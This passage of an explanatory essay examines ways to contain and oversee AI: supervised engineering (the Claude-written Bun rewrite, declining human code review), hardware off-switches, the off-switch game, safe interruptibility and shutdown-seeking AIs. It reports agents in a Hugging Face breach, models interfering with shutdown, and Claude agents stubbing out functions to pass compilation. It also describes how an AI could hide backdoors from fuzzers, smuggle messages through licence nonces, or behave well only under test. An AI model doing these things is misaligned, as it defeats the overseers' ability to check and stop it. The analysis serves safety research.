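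The July records contain hints of this. Some agents had started a message board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Two agents thought of setting up a personal mailbox about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe the second came up with the idea independently. Agents also immediately understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. None of this proves that copies can coordinate in isolation, since these agents were already sharing a store.

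Separation can stop copies of an AI from sharing what they find, even when it doesn't stop them from searching. Suppose 1,200 copies want to search 1,200 places for a password and can't discuss who goes where. If each picks a place at random, together they will cover about 63% of the places (1 − 1/e) instead of all of them. But a copy that finds the password can't pass it to the others.

Separation is therefore useful against any plan that depends on something one copy learns along the way, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but it does little against a plan that every copy can follow from the start. For example, copies might all decide to ignore each other's misconduct, or to behave well until some public event and then act together. The people running them could hide the date and the news from them in a laboratory, but would struggle to do so in a product that reads its users' documents.

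For the same reason, a model is a poor choice to guard its own copies. A different model is a better guard. However, GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack led by a different model, and agents running on a third model used what the attackers had left behind.

The similarity can also help the keepers. If they test one copy in private and it tries to cheat, they learn something about all the others without revealing the test to them. But if that copy recognises the test and behaves well because of it, the result will mislead the keepers about every copy.

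## Letting AI build things only under human supervision

An AI isolated from the outside world and from other AIs can still do harm through what it builds. When people use its code or designs outside its isolated environment, they also release anything hidden in them. The rule of supervised engineering would block this route by requiring someone who understands the work to check and approve it before anyone uses it.

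Supervising what an AI builds also protects the other safeguards. An AI in a weak robot body could design a stronger one, and an AI that is barred from changing its own code could write a successor without that restriction. An AI could also put a backdoor in the software that guards it. People would refuse if the AI asked openly for any of these, so it would have to hide them in work that people want.

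People can inspect some things an AI builds more thoroughly than others. An engineer can weigh a robot arm and test its motors, and a programmer with enough time can read a program line by line. Nobody can read a neural network that way, because its weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. A person approving a new AI has to rely on the code and data that produced it and on how it behaves in tests.

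### Safety that must survive every upgrade

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox consider a machine that can design AIs as well as a human engineer can. It could design a better AI, which could design a better one still, and any safety mechanism would have to keep working after thousands of such generations. They expect superintelligent AIs to outwit whatever rules people impose, so they want the AI to have safe goals from the beginning and pass them on to its successors. They would add an outside check to this motivation selection. Ideally, each generation would supply a proof, which somebody else could verify, that it and its next upgrade are safe.

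A small risk in each upgrade adds up quickly. If every upgrade has a 99.9% chance of keeping the AI safe, the chance that it stays safe through a thousand upgrades is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, each upgrade could have at most about a 1-in-100,000 chance of going wrong. People who check every upgrade could stop the first bad one if they recognise it.

Yampolskiy and Fox expect some help from the AI itself, because an AI that wants something has a reason to keep its goals from changing. They borrow the example of Gandhi, who would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people. But by the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would try to preserve them in its successors too.

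They consider research into artificial general intelligence unethical unless careful safety design comes first, but they accept research on AI for a narrow job, such as sorting mail. Review boards like those for medical research would decide which kind a proposal is, and could impose anything from supervision to a complete ban on the dangerous kind. They cite as a precedent the rules for recombinant DNA that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference and have largely followed since.

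The precedent is encouraging, but the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox describe oversee universities, and AI companies now do much of the leading research. A board that approves a project at the start also won't see the code that an AI writes later. Somebody has to check that code as it is written, and AIs now write code very fast.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May. He wanted Rust because its compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash.

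The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to about 64 copies of Claude translated it at once, finishing in 11 days with Sumner supervising. They got through about 48,700 lines a day. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reading a day's lines takes about 122 hours, which is full-time work for 15 people. The Rust version was longer. The change Sumner accepted added 1,009,272 lines, enough to occupy 29 full-time reviewers over the same 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up with that would take 195 reviewers.

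A complete human review would still have taken less work than rewriting the code by hand. Sumner estimates that a manual rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year. One person could read everything once in 8 to 15 months, depending on which line count is used. It would have been hard to find 15 or more people who knew both languages and Bun itself and could all start at once.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but for the rest he relied on other checks:

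- Bun already had a large collection of automatic tests, with over a million individual checks, and they worked whichever language Bun was written in. He accepted the new version only when it passed all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor, without deleting or skipping any.
- Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their instructions told them to assume that it was wrong.
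- Rust's compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed.
- He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. When something went wrong later, he changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work.

He needed to watch the agents. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and began adding long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours this stopped.

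The new version had 19 known faults that the old one lacked, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One such line worked in the build that developers use for testing but was missing from the build that users receive. Human reviewers comparing the two programs could easily have missed it too.

This is a good result for a program of that size, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The tests check that Bun does what it should, not that it does nothing else. If a misaligned AI had added a function that responded only to a secret input, Bun could still have passed every test.

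Since 17 June the new version has been running inside Claude Code, the tool many programmers use to give Claude work. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. So Claude wrote much of the software that Claude Code now depends on. Sumner says that, apart from a faster start, hardly anybody noticed the switch. That is a good result for an engineer, but users would probably not notice a well-hidden flaw either.

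### What happened to human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose and that are then accepted into the shared code.

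The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Total output per developer slightly more than doubled, partly because of changes that affected the whole company.

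| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. Most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

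The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up in general. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once AI reviewers and silent approvals have replaced careful reading, and developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, would not appear in these figures.

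A flaw that an AI had hidden on purpose would also be missed, since nobody would know to undo it. The study did not look for sabotage, and nothing in it suggests that there was any. It does show how supervision can weaken in a company that never decided to give it up. The company set a target and measured only that. It also used AI enthusiastically, with no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller effects.

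The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, by which the slow part of a job limits how much faster the whole can get. If review took 20% of the time before and AI makes the writing ten times as fast, review takes up 71% of the time that remains, so any manager who wants more speed will look at review next.

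### AI that helps to build AI

Human supervision matters most when an AI is building another AI, because a flaw in the new AI could pass to everything it builds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs and how well people oversee its agents. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

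Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the Epoch AI scale behind this figure, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5. Supervision at AL4 could mean reading everything Claude wrote or only looking over the result.

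According to Anthropic's figures on oversight, people could individually review very little of its AI agents' activity. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people received the 50 or so most serious cases. The monitors analysed over a billion decisions that month, so people saw one escalated case for about every 4.5 million decisions. Staff also see agents' work in other ways, such as when assigning tasks or using the results, but automated systems do nearly all the routine monitoring.

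OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human worked. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures running time and does not mean the agents did the work of three researchers.

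Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half still needed somebody to step in at least once. This is inefficient, but it gives people a reason to look at what the agent is doing. As agents improve, people will probably step in less often, and researchers who are never needed may stop looking at the agent's work.

Both companies measured themselves, and both have an interest in appearing advanced and in control. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. OpenAI used an AI to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary. The results are also hard to compare because Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work, while OpenAI's intern is a level of ability. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor figures like these, with the same kind of access as its own risk teams.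 OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to publish their progress towards self-improving AI, and admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way to such AI safely.

### The proposal to ban AI from building AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than supervision with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they presented in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar says it would outlaw "AI building AI", meaning recursive self-improvement. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new government department had written safety rules. People who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could have to surrender their technology for destruction. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

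A ban on using AI for this work would remove the competitive pressure to supervise it less. Without a ban, a company that reads all the code its AI writes falls behind one that doesn't. A ban would also spare regulators from judging whether a company's reviewers understood what they approved.

The law's effect would depend on how much autonomy it allowed. If it prohibited only fully autonomous work, AL5 on Epoch AI's scale, it would stop nothing that Anthropic says it does today. If it also covered AL4, it would stop about a quarter of the company's research and development, and if it started at AL3, over 90%. Some cases would be hard to classify at any level. For example, Bun is an ordinary program that Claude largely rewrote, but Claude Code runs on it and helps Anthropic's engineers build new models.

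OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also research safety, and a broad ban would stop that too. Under a narrow restriction, however, the work can move elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power that one group of research jobs used on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A ban on only the most capable AIs might similarly shift the building to slightly weaker ones.

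### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

If people keep using AI-written code that they can't read in full, something else has to do part of the checking. Automated tests can find mistakes that a compiler lets through. When the new Bun first ran through the project's automated tests, 972 test files failed, although Rust's compiler had already accepted the code. But a test covers only the cases it tries. After the translation, Sumner's team set up a program that constantly feeds varied inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. It has run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. If a hidden function responded only to one particular sequence of eight bytes, 100 billion random tries would have about a 1-in-184-million chance of finding it, because there are 2^64 such sequences. The team's program does better than random guessing because it records which parts of the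 code each input reaches, but an AI that knew this could take it into account when hiding the function.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and the AI supplies the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A simple program can check the proof, so people don't need to trust the AI and have to read only the specification, which is often much shorter than the code.

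But they have to get the specification right. A proof that the new Bun behaves exactly like the old one would have guaranteed that it kept all the old bugs. For many programs no complete specification exists, and nobody knows how to write one for an AI that is safe to release. Yampolskiy and Fox add that one bug in a self-improving system would void the guarantee, and that a hardware fault could introduce one after the proof was finished.

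Their deepest worry is about an AI that has to verify its successors. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore can't establish in general that whatever its successor proves in the same system will be true. The AI can still prove particular facts about particular programs, so the theorem doesn't rule out verified software, but it does make a chain of proofs from one generation to the next much harder to build.

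AI reviewers can check code as fast as AI writes it, without a formal specification. They found real errors in Bun, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. But people then have to supervise the reviewers as well, because a reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, or even collude with it, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach make plausible.

Some evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers share blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a person would. But 81.8% of the points that only AIs raised were correct,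 so an AI is a useful addition to a human panel. These figures may not carry over to code review, though Sumner's reviewers were all copies of the model that wrote the code and so may have shared its blind spots.

Sumner dealt with this partly by supervising the reviewers, checking whether they were catching real differences between the two versions and following the translation guide. A company could also plant known errors in the code and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure their skill at spotting ordinary mistakes, but it would be less informative about a reviewer that recognised the planted errors and reported only those.

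People can also limit their own reading to the riskiest code. About 27,000 lines of the new Bun are in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler relaxes its memory checks. One reviewer could read those in 68 hours, or less than two weeks of work. A deliberate back door can work without memory errors, so the reviewer would also have to read the code that handles passwords, network connections and updates. Together, these parts might still be small enough for a few people to read properly.

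The people reading a superintelligent AI's designs might not understand them, which would be a bigger problem than a shortage of readers. The AI's keepers could extend Sumner's rule about long explanations and refuse any design they can't follow, but the AI might still deceive them with a design that only looks simple. They would also have to reject every invention beyond human understanding, including many that people would want a superintelligent AI for.

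## Off-switches placed out of an AI's reach

People who supervise an AI will sometimes approve work they should have rejected, and then they need a way to stop the AI. An off-switch does this and lets them restart the AI later. Ordinary computers already have off-switches, but if software operates the switch, an AI that controls the software may be able to block it. Some proposals therefore call for a switch built into hardware that the AI can't change.

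*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) describes such a switch for the specialised chips that run large AI models. Petrie designed it mainly with human adversaries in mind. He worries most about a secret project, with about a billion dollars and a good knowledge of hardware, to run 10,000 or more chips without permission. But the switch would also stop a misaligned AI running on the chips, because the AI couldn't rewrite their circuits with code.

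### How a chip would get permission to run

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore makes "off" the normal state. The chip works only as long as it keeps receiving permission, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. Small circuits called security blocks, thousands of them on each chip, enforce this. Each block goes through the same steps:

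1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip passes the nonce to whoever authorises its use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce, and sends the licence back.
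4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine, the block increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
5. Every operation that the block permits uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Nonces are extremely unlikely to repeat, because a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 trillion of the 3.4 × 10^38 possible ones. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret in it.

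Each block controls a small function that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. If a few blocks switch off their functions, the chip's results are wrong. To unlock the chip, an attacker has to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker can disable a block cleanly 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of disabling them all cleanly is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The blocks would also take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

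That calculation assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. A design flaw shared by all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, would let the attacker defeat them all at once. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and would require several independent parties to cooperate in signing licences.

### What Petrie concedes, and how slow the switch would be

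The design works only in new chips. Petrie concedes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the old. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had the blocks from a certain date, chips without them would still supply half of the total ten months later and a tenth after 33 months. The switch could not stop an AI that copied itself onto those older machines.

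The leading chip designers would also have to cooperate, and a flaw in the blocks could lock out legitimate users. Outsiders would have to investigate the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before they could trust the result.

Another concession is that sending out the nonces could leak information. They take up about 10 kilobytes, enough for about 40 pages of English text at one bit per character, which may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. An AI that took over the software that collects the nonces could replace some of them with a message. The affected blocks would then get no valid licence, but the AI might accept that if it needed to send only a few lines.

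The switch would also be slow, because the authoriser stops a chip by withholding its next licence, and the chip keeps running until it has used up its current allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't interrupt legitimate work. The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an AI that ran at a tenth of full speed could make one day's allowance last ten days. A switch that takes several days to act would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running commands on its servers the day after they found the credentials.

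Cutting the power is much faster, and the two methods work well together because the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. Nobody could then restart the chip without fresh permission, even if the AI persuaded a technician to turn the power back on.

### Out of the AI's reach but within people's

People have to be able to reach an off-switch that the AI can't, but the AI can usually communicate with those people. The AI may persuade them, as Yudkowsky persuaded three of five volunteers when he played a confined AI. They may also misunderstand what the AI is doing or react too slowly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of trading shares within milliseconds, where no person could process the data in time to make a sensible decision.

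Petrie leaves open who would issue the licences, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. His design gives cautious keyholders an advantage. If five of seven keyholders have to sign every licence, any three can stop the chips by refusing, and an AI trying to keep running would have to win over at least five. But a million chips with a thousand blocks each would need two billion licences a day if each block needed two. No group of people could consider these individually, so software would issue them by default. Somebody would then have to notice a problem and decide to stop the software, as with an ordinary off-switch.

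The keys create a similar conflict. If somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie wants backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. An AI might also want to use the switch instead of disabling it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists many unsolved problems with a national or international off-switch, including who should control it, when they should press it, and how to keep a misaligned AI from shutting off other AIs. A misaligned AI could begin by turning off the AIs that monitor it, if they ran on chips with the same switch.

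In experiments, language models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Since no arrangement puts the keyholders entirely out of an AI's reach, some researchers have looked for ways to remove the AI's reason to interfere, which is a form of motivation selection. Wängberg and colleagues distinguish four ways: make the AI indifferent to a shutdown, keep it from learning that a shutdown is possible, make it prefer to be off, or make it unsure what people want so that it leaves decisions to them.

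*The shutdown problem* (2024) requires an AI to shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper suggest that AIs satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether somebody presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

### The off-switch game

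Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when uncertainty about people's wishes would make an AI leave its switch alone. Stuart Russell is one of them. Their AI wants whatever is best for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off-switch first. This is worth E[U], the average value of the action, weighted by the AI's probabilities.
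- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the AI off if U is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with negative values replaced by zero. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is always at least as good as the other options.

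Suppose the AI thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then

- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,
- switching off is worth 0, and
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does best to defer. If the person switches it off, it learns that the action would have been harmful, and by its own standards it has lost nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a bolt of lightning that switches the AI off at random. The AI can't learn from the lightning whether the action was good, so it would have reason to protect itself. Russell's coffee robot treats people like lightning, because it takes its goal as given and can learn nothing from being stopped.

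The AI's incentive to defer depends entirely on its uncertainty. If it is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. At 90% confidence, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9, a gain of 2. The gain falls to 0.2 at 99% confidence and 0.02 at 99.9%. In the model, waiting also loses nothing. In practice a delay loses some value, and at 99.9% confidence a loss of more than 0.02 would be enough to make the AI act without deferring.

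### When the person makes mistakes

People don't always press the switch at the right time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off-switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler would probably press the switch for no good reason.

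To see the effect in numbers, suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, the AI then gets +10 only if the action is good and the person allows it, and −20 if the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 20 = 6 − 14q.

This falls to zero when q is about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the AI would do better to switch itself off. If the AI is more confident that the action is good, it tolerates far fewer mistakes, and it acts without asking when the person exceeds the limit.

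| AI's confidence that U is +10 and not −20 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (it switches itself off) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% (it acts) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% (it acts) |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% (it acts) |

The kind of mistake people make also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person in the original example allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring is still worth about 5.1, not much less than 6, so the AI can safely defer to somebody careless about small things. Deferring is less safe when people make serious mistakes,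 which an AI's keepers might well do if they didn't understand its plan or if the AI was misleading them.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can give an AI reason to act without asking. It adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5 (a 90% chance of a booking worth 45 on average). But she might mishear the question, lie, or not know what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

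One reply is that an AI ought to overrule people who are probably wrong. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if the AI starts with sensible beliefs about what people want, but an AI with strange starting beliefs will overrule people who are right. In his more alarming example, also from Russell, an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, even though the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

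This objection is serious because designers made the AI uncertain to avoid having to write down the right goal, which nobody knows how to do. If wrong starting beliefs can lead the AI to ignore the switch, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier. He adds that some AIs might avoid learning what people think. For instance, an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst possible outcome may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

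Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is too unsure of people's wishes becomes ineffective, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the AI in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether the person presses the switch. An AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself what to do.

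A superintelligent AI would have many other sources of information. It would probably be more confident than today's models about what people want, and it would have a good idea of how often people make mistakes. Both would give it less reason to defer, so the argument offers the least protection against superintelligent AI, which people would have the greatest need to stop.

### Agents that learn to ignore interruptions

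Reinforcement learning agents can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It should carry boxes, but half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns have changed what the robot does, even though it hasn't disabled its off-switch.

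One proposal is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about its task. When somebody presses the interrupt button, the agent's own program temporarily follows different instructions, such as "stop moving", as though the agent had chosen them. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented this as a new approach to corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct or stop it.

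Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. After an action, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose an agent enters a room where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, somebody stops it there half the time, and it values the next step at 90% of the present one. Q-learning values entering the room at 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether or not anyone stops the agent. Sarsa gets 9 when the agent carries on and 0 when somebody stops it, an average of 4.5, so the agent may learn to avoid the room. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa slightly so that, after an interruption, it uses the action the agent would have chosen.

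They left open whether a similar repair works for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one of these, policy gradient, among the methods that are not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. This matters because companies generally use policy-gradient methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

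The guarantee requires the button to fail some of the time while the agent is learning, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. In Orseau and Armstrong's most general proof, a press fails with probability 1/log(t + 1) after t steps. That is still about 7% after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for a robot's emergency stop.

The same proof shows that great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist its off-switch, contrary to a common claim about superintelligence. It concerns an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any predictable world that a computer could simulate, and such an agent can be safely interruptible. But nobody could build this agent, and the proof describes only what happens in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward.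 And an agent that takes no account of interruptions has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might break the switch by accident and not repair it.

How people intervene may also matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner, the "child", that can disable its supervisor, the "mother". In all five repetitions of the experiment, the child frequently disabled the mother when her interventions stopped it from earning its own reward, but the chance that it did so rounded to zero when she corrected it instead of stopping it. This fits the warehouse example, since a learner has less reason to avoid interventions that take away less of its reward. However, this is a toy simulation and provides little evidence about large models.

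### Giving an AI the goal of being turned off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, March 2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being turned off, with useful work as a secondary goal. An AI too weak to turn itself off does the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous can turn itself off, so it shuts down before it does any harm. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

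He would put the AI in a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as hard to escape from as possible. A simple, fast and reliable off-switch would sit just outside the inner sandbox. The AI could therefore reach the switch only if it had become capable enough to worry its keepers.

The difficult part is making every dangerous ability a way out of the inner sandbox. If the keepers fear the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page and tell the AI that a single visit to the page will shut the AI down. If they fear it could manipulate people, they can give it puzzles about what people are thinking, and open the sandbox when it solves them. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person, or the AI might try manipulating someone first.

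This arrangement would solve the problem that an AI may hide its abilities from ordinary tests and tripwires. An AI that wants to be off has a reason to use a dangerous ability as soon as it gets one. Conitzer also expects that developers could combine the method with other safety measures, so that it would matter only if those failed.

But a strong wish to be off could itself be dangerous:

- The AI might choose a destructive way to shut itself down. Conitzer's extreme example is blowing up the world.
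- It might first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off, or spend a long time changing the world to suit its plan.
- If it knew that people shut down dangerous AIs, it might behave dangerously to make them do it.
- It might help similar AIs to shut down, in the belief that they will then do the same for it.

Conitzer would tell the AI to shut down quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible, but he admits that nobody knows how to specify this precisely. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to have the intended goal. An AI trained to complete every task might delay shutting down until it had finished its secondary task.

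People could also defeat the method. When an AI turns itself off, its owners lose a product, and the obvious remedy is to switch it back on and strengthen the inner sandbox. If they do this every time, the inner sandbox will eventually hold a dangerous AI. The AI might also work well for years, until whole industries depend on it, and then find a way to switch itself off.

Conitzer lists the assumptions a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape from the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If all this holds, nobody ever builds the dangerous AI. He considers these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. The assumption that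 developers will stop looks especially doubtful, because a developer who stops can't be sure that competitors will do the same.

### When a switch is enough

Even an AI that never resists can be hard to stop. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off a computer is often a practical and effective safeguard. But they argue that it works only if people identify the danger in time, the dangerous activity is confined to machines they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard.

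OpenAI's agents show why people need to recognize danger in time. The company could stop its test runs at any time, but two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face its staff saw agents using a message board and let the run continue. A better switch would not have changed that decision. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can stop an AI on a warning sign alone, before people understand the problem. Such limits act faster than people but cause more false alarms, and staff who lose a day's work to each one will want to loosen the limits.

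An AI is harder to stop when its activity spreads beyond one machine. Several copies may be running in different data centres, companies or countries, and their results may feed into other automatic systems. Switching off one copy helps only if the rest depend on it or somebody can stop them too. Switching an AI off also doesn't undo what it has already done. By the time OpenAI stopped its agents, they had copied private code from Hugging Face.

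A walking robot is the simplest example of why a stop must do no greater harm, since it may fall on somebody when it loses power. Sienicki and Sienicki are more concerned with finance, medicine, communications and power supplies. If a hospital or an electricity grid relies on an AI, its operators may have the legal right and the technical means to switch it off but not dare to. The longer they rely on it, the more likely they are to lose the staff and skills needed to manage without it.

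Suppose that switching off such a system for a day would cost $1 billion, and its operators think there is a 1% chance that it is about to cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, half the cost of the shutdown, so they would wait until the risk passed 2%. If a tested backup cut the cost of the shutdown to $100 million, that threshold would fall to 0.2%.

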